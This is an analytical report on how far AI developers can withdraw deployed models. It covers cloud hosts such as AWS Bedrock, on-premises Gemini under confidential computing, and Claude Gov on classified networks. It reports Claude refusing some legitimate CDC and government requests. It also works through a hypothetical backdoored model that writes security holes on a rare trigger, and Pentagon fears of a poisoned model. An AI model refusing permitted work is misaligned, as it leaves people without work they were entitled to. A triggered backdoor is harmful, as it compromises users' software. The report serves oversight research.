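The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the best-documented case of a developer having a partner cloud cut off access to its models. At 9:26 pm Eastern time on 12 June, four hours and five minutes after Anthropic received the government's directive, AWS announced in a notice that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to both models for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves the notice, and Reuters carried the same statement that day in *BRIEF-AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*.

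The interval includes the time Anthropic took to decide what to do and contact Amazon, as well as the time Amazon took to act. AWS might have cut off access before it posted the notice, or some regions might have kept serving the models afterwards. Four hours is therefore an estimate of how long the whole process took, not of how fast AWS can switch off a model.

AWS's notice presented the shutdown as something Anthropic had asked for. This fits the technical documentation, in that Anthropic made the decision and AWS carried it out. But Anthropic's request was backed by a government directive. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department's letter. AWS had a strong legal reason to comply, whatever its contract with Anthropic required. A developer acting on its own judgement could rely only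 on its contract and persuasion.

The request was also easy to carry out. Both models were new, so few customers could have come to depend on them, and AWS only had to block access, not install anything. Repairs can take longer; the September 2025 routing fix took two weeks to roll out.

Access also returned quickly. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available on Bedrock again the next day, as the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod found in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). AWS presumably kept its copies of the weights throughout. If so, the episode shows that AWS will stop serving a model on request, but not whether it would delete one.

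No comparable time is public for Google. Anthropic probably did not need Microsoft's help on Foundry, because Claude ran there on infrastructure that Anthropic managed, according to the Microsoft documentation that Meyer cited in April.

Hosting through a cloud also makes it harder to exclude only some users, such as the foreign nationals the directive covered. AWS knows which company holds an account, but the person typing the prompts may be an employee or customer of that company. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. Without such controls, a developer that has to exclude some users may again have to withdraw the model from everyone.

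According to press reports summarised in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), Amazon also took its researchers' findings about Fable 5 to the White House before the government acted. According to some of them, Amazon told Anthropic first. Anthropic considered the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models could find them too. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg that Amazon would often see Anthropic as an enemy because the two companies sell competing models.

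In June the host was apparently more alarmed than the developer, whereas the usual worry is that a host will keep running a model after its developer wants it stopped. A host that tests the models it sells gives customers a second check on safety, but if it also competes with the developer, outsiders will find it hard to judge how far to trust its concerns.

### Whether Amazon or Google may keep the weights

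Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, so either might have bargained for more than permission to host Claude. Neither has announced a licence like Microsoft's. The full agreements are private, but three sets of official documents give some indirect evidence.

The US Federal Trade Commission had the best access to the contracts. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. They found that the cloud companies had received rights to equity and a share of revenue, and some rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. The partnerships could also give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that other companies lacked. The staff were studying competition, and their main findings do not cover who may recall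 a faulty model.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024 and investigated neither in depth. In September it cleared Amazon's because Anthropic's UK business was too small for the merger rules to apply, so that decision shows little about Amazon's rights. In November it decided that it did not believe Google had gained material influence over Anthropic's policy. This is some evidence that Google cannot overrule Anthropic on which models to sell, but Google may still have a narrow right to keep hosting an existing model.

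The most recent documents are the 33 exhibits in Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) inventories the contracts among them. It lists financing agreements with AWS and Google, a chip lease and a credit agreement, but no agreement under which a cloud company hosts Claude. Anthropic may have judged that no single hosting agreement was important enough to file, or treated these agreements as ordinary sales contracts.

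Large parts of the financing agreements are redacted, including prices and the targets that trigger some of the funding. Securities rules allow a company to redact only terms that are not material to investors. A permanent right for Amazon to use Claude's weights would surely be material, so it is unlikely to be in the redacted parts. It could still be in a contract that Anthropic did not file.

The two companies' shares give them little formal power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that its strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of stock with no vote on most matters. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon valued its holding at about $74 billion in April, all of it in non-voting preferred stock and notes that can convert into shares. Amazon cannot use those shares to vote down a decision to withdraw a model.

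Money could influence the decision in other ways. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, so withdrawing a bestselling model could in principle delay funding that Anthropic is counting on. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic has also committed at least $276 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft for computing, which it owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Even if no host has a right to keep a model running, Anthropic would still be paying for that capacity after it stopped earning money from the model.

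On this evidence, Amazon and Google are most likely permitted to hold Claude's weights only to serve the model, and lose that permission when Anthropic ends the offering. They may have a transition period so that customers can move to another version. In an emergency, Anthropic's ability to withdraw a model would depend on whether it can cut that period short and whether the host must then delete its copies, and neither is clear from the public documents.

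### A flawed Claude model on all three clouds

If the version that plants security holes in response to a rare trigger were a Claude model, Anthropic could switch it off by itself on Foundry and on Claude Platform on AWS, probably within minutes. The company would do better to contact Amazon and Google first, or at the same time, so that customers' software did not fail over to a copy still running.

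Both hosts would probably agree, for much the same reasons Microsoft would if an OpenAI model were flawed. Amazon's own products may also be exposed, because AWS's service terms list its coding assistants, Amazon Q and Kiro, among the products that may use Bedrock. If Amazon acted as it did in June, the version would be off Bedrock within several hours of Anthropic's decision. The main risk of delay is that Amazon or Google would want to see the evidence first, because this time there would be no government order.

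If AWS refused, Anthropic, as the seller, could use its terms with customers to suspend their permission to use the model, and notify AWS. AWS would then be in an awkward legal position, serving the model to customers who no longer had permission to use it. But its servers would still answer requests until someone at AWS stopped them.

Anthropic might prefer to block the trigger and leave the model running. Some of Fable 5's safeguards on Bedrock can block a prompt before the model processes it, so an existing filter could check for the trigger. However, AWS runs that infrastructure and would have to install any update itself or allow Anthropic to install it.

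Customers would notice the shutdown when their requests began to fail. Anthropic's own API has a server-side setting for falling back to another model, but neither Bedrock nor Foundry supports it, so customers there have to build the fallback into their own software. Customers who had not done so would need to choose another model and change their code before their applications worked again.

Finding the people already affected would be harder than stopping the model. Their software would still contain the security holes, and someone would have to search past prompts for the trigger to find out whom to warn. On Google's platform, Anthropic could itself search the shared logs for Fable 5. On Bedrock, only AWS could search, and only for models whose traffic it keeps. Some large customers are exempt from that storage until the end of 2026. For everyone else, the records last up to 30 days, so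 if Anthropic discovered the flaw two months after release, the evidence from the first month would be gone.

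## Models installed on a customer's own hardware

Some banks, factories and ministries cannot or will not send their data to a cloud company, so they need the model on their own premises. If a developer agrees to this, the customer might copy the weights or keep using a version that the developer wants to withdraw. Encryption built into the processors can greatly reduce the risk of copying, but it helps the developer withdraw a version only if the machine needs permission from someone other than the customer to keep running.

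Google's Gemini is the best-documented example. In April 2025, Google announced that it would offer Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, a form of its cloud software that runs in customers' own buildings (Shirodkar 2025, *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*). According to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*, Gemini was to be the first proprietary frontier model that companies could install on-premises. Anthropic and OpenAI did not then support this for their latest models.

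### The connected and air-gapped versions

Google sells its Distributed Cloud in two versions, as Sambi (2026) explains in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*. The connected version runs on the customer's hardware, and Google manages the software over the internet. The air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies and has no outside connection.

A connected installation of Gemini runs on a single Dell server with eight Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs). According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer buys and maintains the server, while Google supplies, deploys and manages the software. A Google technician has to visit to install it. Under Google Cloud's *Installation requirements*, the customer must also open its firewall so that the server can reach Google for management, model downloads and security checks. The server also sets its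 clock from Google's time servers.

Google Cloud's *How it works* describes a "heartbeat", a continuing exchange between the server and Google that confirms the protected software is still intact. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the parts of the server that hold the model shut down until the heartbeat resumes.

An air-gapped installation is disconnected from outside networks, so it cannot send the vendor a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is running. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how staff update the platform's software. They download it elsewhere, carry it in on a portable drive and compare its checksum, a short code that would change if anyone had altered the files. The model is presumably delivered in a similar way. Customers cannot install the air-gapped platform on their own hardware, according to Google Cloud's *Google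 Distributed Cloud air-gapped frequently asked questions*. Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash generally available on the platform in October 2026, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*.

### How the hardware protects the weights

Ordinary encryption protects a model file while it is stored or being transferred. But the model's weights must be decrypted to run it, and anyone with full control of the machine can normally read them from its memory. Confidential computing closes this gap by keeping the memory encrypted too. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that GDC supports it on both CPUs and GPUs.

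The details vary between products, but the usual sequence is as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the encrypted file to the customer. The file is useless without the key.
2. The machine starts a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off computer inside the computer. As the software loads, the processor computes a fingerprint of it.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. This proves to an outsider that a genuine chip is running that exact software. The procedure is called remote attestation.
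4. A verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If they match, it issues a pass.
5. The machine shows the pass to whoever guards the key, and the guard sends the key into the confidential virtual machine.
6. The confidential virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins answering requests.

Google Cloud calls steps 4 and 5 a "passport model" in the documentation for its attestation service, because the machine collects a document from one party and presents it to another. The guard can be a key management system, a program that stores keys and controls who gets them.

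The customer's administrators can switch the machine on and off, send it prompts and read the answers, but if they inspect the memory they see only encrypted data. If they change the software to write the weights to a file, the fingerprint changes and the guard withholds the key. The protection also shields the customer's prompts. The Paypers' *nvidia teams up with google cloud to bring ai reasoning to businesses* describes protecting both weights and prompts. This hardware protection has known weaknesses, particularly against an attacker with physical access to the machine, so it makes copying difficult but not impossible.

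None of this stops a customer from using the model. After step 6, the key is already inside the machine, which can keep running the model for as long as it has power. A developer that discovers a serious flaw the following week cannot block further use by withholding approval, because the machine does not request approval again.

The developer can withdraw the model only if the machine has to request another key or some other renewal of its permission, the developer controls the reply or can influence whoever gives it, and the software stops if the request is refused. Confidential computing helps with the last condition because the customer cannot remove the instruction to stop without changing the software's fingerprint.

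### Who can refuse the next key

The connected version of GDC appears to meet all three conditions. The server must maintain a heartbeat with Google, and the model stops if the heartbeat stops. Google could presumably stop a customer's model by not responding to the server's heartbeat. But Google describes the heartbeat in that documentation as a security check and does not say it would use it to withdraw a model, so its ability to do so is an inference from the design.

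With most software, a customer who fears a remote shutdown can prevent it by unplugging the network cable. On a connected GDC server, unplugging the cable would stop Gemini after half an hour. This also makes the model less reliable, because an internet fault lasting longer than that would stop it even in a hospital or factory where everything else was working.

Stopping the heartbeat suspends the model without deleting it. The server has six drives, totaling about 92 terabytes, for the confidential virtual machines' data. They probably hold the encrypted weights, so that the model can restart when the connection returns. Google could make a withdrawal permanent by never releasing the key again. Destroying every copy of a key has the same effect as deleting every file encrypted with it, including forgotten backups.

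Google Cloud vice presidents Gupta and Haridas write in *Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world* that Google cannot remotely access or shut down customers' workloads on the air-gapped version, because there is no physical connection. They name NATO's communications agency, the German armed forces and Britain's Ministry of Defence among the organisations that have chosen this version. Customers can have a company other than Google operate the system.

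Google does not appear to have explained who guards the key to Gemini's weights in such an installation. There are several ways to arrange it:

- A key management system on the site could hold the key. The site's operator could then restart the model whenever it liked.
- The key could be sealed inside the hardware, which would release it only to approved software. A restart would again need nobody's permission, although the operator might not be able to move the model to another machine.
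- Google could issue a key or licence file that expires, so that someone would have to carry in a new one from time to time.
- Google could require a technician to unlock the model after every shutdown.

Restarting the system probably doesn't require Google's involvement. Gupta and Haridas describe the air-gapped platform as designed to stay disconnected permanently, and a military customer is unlikely to accept a system that needs a visit from its supplier after each power cut. Attestation can also work offline if the site keeps the certificates it needs. An expiring licence is harder to rule out, because a customer could renew one by hand without connecting to a network.

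Most of what Google says about letting customers hold their own encryption keys concerns the customer's data. A ministry that controls the key to its own documents can stop Google from reading them, but that does not mean it also controls the key to Gemini.

A third product, Google Cloud Dedicated, falls between the other two. A local company, such as S3NS in France, runs a separate copy of Google's cloud in its own country. According to Gupta and Haridas, the operator can block Google's software updates in exceptional circumstances, reverse changes Google has made, and keep running for up to 12 months without a connection to Google. It also changes the encryption keys after a disconnection, which shuts Google out.

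The Taiwanese press report *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) says Google plans to bring Gemini to Dedicated but has not set a date. If Gemini runs there on the same terms as everything else, Google would need the local operator's agreement to withdraw a version, and probably to install a corrected one. This requirement would help protect European customers against an order from the US government, but it would also let the operator ignore a genuine safety warning.

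### The Cirrascale appliance

In April 2026 Cirrascale, a San Diego company that rents out computers for AI, began offering Gemini on a Dell server that Google doesn't own. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, told Michael Nuñez in an interview for VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), "As soon as the power is off, the model is gone." VentureBeat explained that the model stays entirely in volatile memory, which loses its contents without electricity, and never in permanent storage.

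Taken literally, this would give Google great power over the appliance, because every power cut would erase the only copy on the site and the customer would need a new delivery before it could use Gemini again. Driggers described two ways that new versions arrive. The appliance connects to Google over a private line, or, for customers who can never connect, Cirrascale takes the old server away, purges it and brings another one with the new model. He did not say that customers need either of these after every power cut.

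It seems more likely that only the unencrypted copy is lost. Google's specification for its own connected version, which also uses a Dell server with eight Nvidia GPUs, includes those large drives for the confidential virtual machines' data. If Cirrascale's appliance is built the same way, an encrypted copy stays on the drives, and a restart needs the key but not a new copy of the model. Driggers's statement would then be true of the unencrypted weights, but we could not infer from it whether Google has to approve the restart.

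In either case, the customer normally controls the server's power, or Cirrascale does if the server is in its data centre. Google cannot rely on the copy disappearing to withdraw the model unless it can make the machine restart.

Driggers described a harsher response to tampering. If someone breaks the rules of confidential computing, the machine switches off and records the violation, and it must then go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. This should deter a customer from trying to extract the weights, but a customer that kept using a flawed version normally would never trigger the shutdown.

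Cirrascale's appliance differs less from Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) than VentureBeat suggested. VentureBeat contrasted the two because the appliance's weights leave Google's infrastructure entirely, but Cirrascale itself sells the product as Gemini on GDC, in connected or fully air-gapped form, and Google's own connected version already runs on servers that customers own. Cirrascale's involvement puts another company between Google and the user. Cirrascale (2026) announced that customers could run Gemini in its data centres, and Driggers said that they could also put the server in their own facilities.

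Cirrascale's involvement could make withdrawal easier or harder. It could probably stop the servers in its own buildings quickly if Google asked, because it holds them and provides software for setting priorities among users and allocating tokens. For servers on a customer's premises, it might have to ask the customer. Google's air-gapped product can involve a similar chain, since *Google Distributed Cloud air gapped*, the Google Cloud support guidelines that form part of the customer agreement, provides for resellers. Google might then have no direct contract with the organisation using the model.

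### How long an expiring licence lets a copy run

A developer can withdraw a model without a permanent connection to the customer's machine if the customer's permission to run the model expires. Suppose the permission lasts L days and the machine renews it each time it expires. The developer then discovers a flaw and refuses the next renewal. If the timing of the discovery is unrelated to the renewal dates, the time left on the current permission is equally likely to be anything from zero to L days, so the copy runs for L/2 more days on average and L days at most.

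With a 30-day licence (L = 30), that is 15 days on average and 30 at most. These figures are illustrative, and no vendor is known to use a licence of this length for a frontier model.

The average wait for one licence to expire is too optimistic for a developer with many customers, because the danger lasts until the last copy stops. If N customers have L-day licences with independent renewal dates, the last licence expires after L × N/(N + 1) days on average. For 20 customers with 30-day licences, that is about 28.6 days, so the developer should plan on nearly the full month.

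Sensible customers also renew early, in case something goes wrong. If they renew a 30-day permission every 10 days, they always have between 20 and 30 days left, and 25 on average. In general, renewing an L-day permission every R days leaves an average of L − R/2 days. A grace period, which lets the software keep working after the permission expires, adds its full length to each of these figures.

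Google's heartbeat works like a licence with a very short life. The server renews its permission almost continuously, so R is close to zero and the model would run for roughly the full 30 minutes after Google stopped answering. For Google Cloud Dedicated, the equivalent figure would be the 12 months that an operator can work alone, if that limit is technical. Google has not said whether the system would stop after a year or only become unsafe to run without updates.

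The connected version also has credentials that expire, although they control access to the model and are not licences for it. Customers' software identifies itself with service account keys, which lasted 14 days in the public preview that began in September 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025). The software uses a key to obtain a pass for sending requests, and Google Cloud's *Create and manage endpoints* explains that the pass lasts 12 hours. If Google only stopped issuing keys, a customer with a new key could keep sending requests for up to 14 and a half days. The heartbeat would cut the customer off far sooner. Google listed the 14-day limit among the preview's known issues, so the limit was probably an inconvenience that Google meant to fix.

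Shorter licences let a developer withdraw a model sooner but make the model less reliable to operate. An air-gapped site needs someone to carry in a new file about 12 times a year with a 30-day licence, and every day with a one-day licence. If a courier is late or the supplier goes bankrupt, a working model stops. An army might reasonably refuse to depend on a model that would expire during a siege. The machine also needs a clock that the operator cannot turn back, which is harder to guarantee without an outside connection.

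One compromise is to restrict the model when its permission to run expires, instead of shutting it down. For instance, it might keep answering questions but lose the ability to write and run code. This would suit a flaw whose effects the developer understood, but would otherwise do little.

### When the customer can read the weights: Mistral and Cohere

The French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere also let customers run models in their own data centres. In the simplest deals, the developer hands over the model files and the customer loads them onto ordinary servers. The customer's administrators can then read the weights, back them up, copy them to another site or train them further. The developer has no key to withhold, so to withdraw the model it must rely on the customer's promise to stop using it and delete it.

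Both companies negotiate contracts with paying customers. The standard licences on weights that they have published for non-commercial use show how much such promises can differ:

- Mistral's research licence lets Mistral end the agreement if the user breaks it. The user must then stop using the model and permanently delete every copy.
- Cohere has published several of its Command models under a Creative Commons non-commercial licence. That licence is irrevocable for as long as the user follows its terms.

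Neither Mistral's licence nor Cohere's would help the developer withdraw a flawed model. Mistral's duty to delete would not apply to a user who had kept to the licence, and Cohere could not cancel its licence just because it had discovered a fault. A private contract can do better, but only if its drafters anticipated the problem. It would need to let the developer end the use of a particular version on safety grounds, with a deadline of hours or days. It should also cover backups and any models the customer has made by training the original further, since these may have inherited the flaw.

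The developer would still have trouble checking that the customer had deleted the model. It can ask for a signed certificate of deletion or send an auditor, but an auditor can't search every drive that a large bank owns. A false certificate would at least expose the customer to a lawsuit. Most companies would delete the model rather than lie in writing, so a promise to delete it has some value, especially when the customer can switch to a better version at little cost.

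Some customers insist on readable weights because the model will keep working if the developer fails, changes its prices or is ordered by its government to stop supplying it. These customers can also inspect the model closely and repair some faults themselves. Readable weights are safer than a locked appliance if the main danger is that the developer disappears, but more dangerous if it is a flaw that only the developer understands.

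A customer may have both kinds of model on the same machine. Lagonsin reports that Google's air-gapped platform also supports Mistral's open models and Google's own Gemma, whose weights anyone can download. A customer that had already installed one of these would still have a model to use if Google withdrew Gemini, so it would have less reason to resist the withdrawal.

### A flawed Gemini on customers' premises

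Suppose Google has just discovered that a version of Gemini writes security holes into code when a rare trigger appears in its input.

| Arrangement | Who owns or supplies the hardware | Who could stop the version | How soon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDC connected | Customer | Customer, or probably Google | About 30 minutes after Google stopped the heartbeat |
| GDC air-gapped | Google supplies it | Customer or its chosen operator | When they agree to |
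| Google Cloud Dedicated, if Gemini becomes available there | Local operator runs it | Local operator | When it agrees to |
| Cirrascale appliance | Cirrascale or customer | Whoever runs the machine; perhaps Google, if connected | Hours or less if the operator agrees |
| Readable weights from another developer | Customer | Customer | When it agrees to |

The entries on Google's power over connected machines, and the estimate for Cirrascale, are inferences from how the systems work. No public record shows Google withdrawing Gemini from a customer's premises against the customer's wishes.

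For connected customers, Google would probably try other measures before stopping the heartbeat. It manages the software, so it could have each server download a corrected version, if one existed. An urgent message might also be enough, because customers can remove a model from service with a single command. Stopping the heartbeat would make sense if a customer ignored the message or the flaw was too dangerous to wait for replies.

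An air-gapped customer would have to learn of the flaw by telephone, letter or a message to someone outside the secure site. Its staff could then stop the model within minutes, but persuading them to do so might take longer, because Google could not demonstrate the fault on their system, and a full description of the trigger would tell an attacker how to exploit it. Some customers would want to reproduce the problem on their own machine before giving up a tool they used every day.

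Google would also know very little about the harm already done. Customers chose these systems to keep their prompts on their own premises, so Google could not search those prompts for the trigger. SiliconANGLE reported that GDC gives customers audit logs. If those logs included the text of prompts, customers could run the search themselves, but Google would first have to trust them with the trigger.

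## Who can reach a model on a classified network

A developer has as little access to a model on a classified network as Google has to Gemini on an air-gapped site, and the model usually reaches users through other companies. Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon have made Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security users, the best-documented case.

### How a model gets in

The Pentagon sorts cloud systems by how sensitive the information on them may be. Impact Levels 4 and 5 cover unclassified information that still needs protection, and Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. Top Secret information belongs on separate networks with their own approval process. Approval at one level does not carry over to a higher one, and each isolated network needs its own copy of the model.

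The developer needs vetting too. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. The clearance lets the company support classified projects but does not put a model on any network. Claude received approval for Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025. By then it had been for several months on Palantir's Secret-level platform, which ran on Amazon's cloud. Scientific American reported that Anthropic was the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified use.

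A developer that works through a prime contractor, a company that holds its own contract with the government, does not have to build and certify a secure data centre. But the model's weights then go onto machines that the contractor, a cloud company or the government runs.

According to the court order, Anthropic trains each new Claude model and hands it to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. The cloud companies and the Pentagon then run security tests and evaluate the model's behaviour, using prompts that resemble real work and comparing the answers with earlier results and with people's responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations, though it responds to feedback. The model goes into operational use only after the Pentagon approves it.

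Someone also has to move the weights onto the isolated network, presumably on a drive or through a one-way link, and connect the model to the programs people use. An expert quoted by Scientific American described Claude as sitting "on top" of existing software in tightly controlled parts of a classified environment. It could summarise information there but was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

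### What Anthropic can do to Claude Gov

Commercial Claude has three layers of protection: training that shapes how the model behaves, filters that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity as it happens, and a usage policy that customers agree to follow. Claude Gov has a weaker second layer, a monitor that scores prompts for risk but cannot block them, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

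The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once it is running on a Pentagon system, and cannot see the prompts. The court drew on the sworn declaration of Anthropic's Thiyagu Ramasamy. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April in its other case, quotes the same evidence: Anthropic staff "cannot log into a Department system to modify or disable a running model". Anthropic can offer a replacement, but the Pentagon can decline to install it.

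The usage policy's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare are purely contractual. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts or directly check whether it complies, but it can learn something about how the military uses Claude through its business partners. Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

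After delivery, Anthropic still affects the model only through its training. A model trained to refuse certain requests will refuse them even on an isolated network. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which upheld one of the Pentagon's actions against the company, gives this point great weight. It notes that restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

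In one such incident, in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. According to the California court, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem, and nothing in the record suggested malice. Anthropic trains Claude Gov to handle classified material that the commercial model may refuse. But if the company trained a model to refuse too much or too little, it could not adjust the copy on the classified network after delivery.

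Anthropic's engineers may still be able to work on a deployed model, for example to help with a repair, but only if the Pentagon lets them in. In a further declaration, Michael listed ways the company could affect its models after delivery, and mentioned "cleared Anthropic engineers". Anthropic replied in its April brief that such engineers would get access only from the Pentagon, to do the Pentagon's work under its supervision.

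### The Pentagon's claims

Michael set out the technical case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March 2026. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behaviour, during a military operation if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's red lines. He argued that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

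Claude's weights do not change after delivery, and Anthropic cannot feed new data into the Pentagon's copy, so the claim about drift is wrong if it means that the weights change. The model can still become less useful, because its training data gets older and the operator may change the software and documents around it. But the Pentagon could detect this in its own tests, and Anthropic would not be causing it.

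The memorandum also accused Anthropic of wanting an approval role in operational decisions. Michael later explained that this referred to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. A commander waiting for an answer might well see this as a veto. But it would have been a contractual veto, and if the commander went ahead without permission, Claude would keep running unless its training led it to refuse.

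In a declaration on 17 March, Michael still said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. According to the California court, his next declaration a week later dropped this claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were telling the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and arguing instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version before delivering it.

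Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the May hearing in the appeals case, Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's side to forget about a real-time kill switch, because the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, put more weight on trust and on the possibility that Anthropic would announce new red lines.

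The Pentagon's later argument is much stronger than its first, because Anthropic controls the training of every new version and a customer cannot read a trillion weights to see what they will do. But the same is true of every developer that sells closed models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was its distrust of Anthropic in particular.

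The California court also noted that the Pentagon tests each version before using it, and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. That was a good reason to reject the government's argument in court, but it does not show that the tests would find a hidden flaw. A flaw might appear only when someone enters a rare trigger, and testers who never entered it would see a model that worked normally.

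### How much weight the declaration can bear

Ramasamy's account served Anthropic's interests, and the court did not have an independent engineer check it. The court decided the case by summary judgment, which allows a ruling without a trial when the two sides do not genuinely disagree about the important facts. "Undisputed" therefore means that the government produced no evidence against the account.

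The government was well placed to produce evidence, because it and its contractors ran the machines. Michael told the court that the Pentagon was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but the government never claimed that the audit had found any. Its lawyers even relied on Ramasamy's account of how the Pentagon tests new models. The judge, Rita Lin, treated the declaration as background when she reviewed the Pentagon's reasons for its action, and wrote that her conclusion about those reasons did not depend on it.

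The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon under a different statute, but this does little to undermine Ramasamy's account. The court summarised the Pentagon's grounds as the restrictions trained into Claude and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation overseas. Either could be a problem even if Anthropic had no live access to the model.

The evidence is strong that Anthropic had no independent access to Claude on Pentagon systems in the first half of 2026. It is weaker for the intelligence agencies, which may have different arrangements.

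### OpenAI's models on classified networks

OpenAI's models first reached a classified network through Microsoft. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had installed a model based on GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies in a cloud cut off from the internet. Like Claude Gov, the model was static. It could read the files that users gave it but did not learn from them. Microsoft announced in April 2025 that its Azure OpenAI service was authorised for every US government classification level.

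Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on the government's classified networks. Anthropic's complaint the following month described Claude as "reportedly" the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. Both statements may be accurate despite the 2024 deployment of OpenAI's model, because Microsoft, rather than OpenAI, deployed it, and did so for intelligence agencies, many of whose systems are separate from the Pentagon's.

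Microsoft ran that cloud and had its own licence to the model, so OpenAI probably had no more access to it than Anthropic has to Claude Gov. To withdraw the model, OpenAI would have needed both Microsoft and the agencies to cooperate.

By September 2026 the military was using OpenAI's models more widely. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying that users of Maven, Palantir's military software, liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. They also had xAI's Grok, which they found faster. It is unclear whether the ChatGPT models on Maven run in Microsoft's air-gapped cloud.

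OpenAI described a different design when it announced its agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026. It said its models would run only in the cloud, with a safety stack that OpenAI operated and could update, and that OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would be involved. This could give OpenAI much more power over its models than Anthropic has over its own, but how much depends on details that neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has published.

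If OpenAI's cleared staff can log in to the servers that run the model, they could stop it themselves. If they control only the filters, they could still in effect switch the model off by blocking every request. The Pentagon could prevent this by requiring its approval for each change to the filters, but OpenAI would then have to wait for approval even in an emergency. The cleared staff may instead only advise the Pentagon and review problems that officials bring to them. In that case, they might learn of misuse sooner than Anthropic would, but they could not stop it.

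| | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems | OpenAI's stated design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can the developer see prompts? | No | Perhaps, through cleared staff |
| Who runs the filters? | Nobody at Anthropic; the monitor only records scores | OpenAI |
| Can the developer update the filters? | No | Yes, perhaps only with the Pentagon's approval |
| Can the developer shut down a version? | No | Unknown |
| Can the developer change the weights? | Only by supplying a new version | Probably only by supplying a new version |

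There is some reason to doubt that the Pentagon gave OpenAI the ability to shut off its model. A few days before the announcement, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic that he had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over the department. It would be odd for the department to reject Anthropic's limits on those grounds and then let OpenAI stop a model during an operation. In an internal memo, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", according to a press report that the California court quotes. But he was criticising a rival that had just won the business Anthropic was losing, and he may not have known how the system would work.

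Even staff with full access would be more limited than on OpenAI's own service. They could not take classified prompts back to the office to study, and most of OpenAI's researchers could not see them. If a fault appeared only on the classified network, a small cleared team would have to investigate it there or reproduce it with unclassified examples.

### A flawed version on a classified network

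Suppose a Claude Gov model writes security holes into code when a prompt contains a rare trigger. Anthropic would know which versions it had delivered, but not which units were using them to write software or whether anyone had entered the trigger. It would have to warn the Pentagon and the contractors, and its Top Secret clearance would at least let some of its staff discuss the problem with them in detail.

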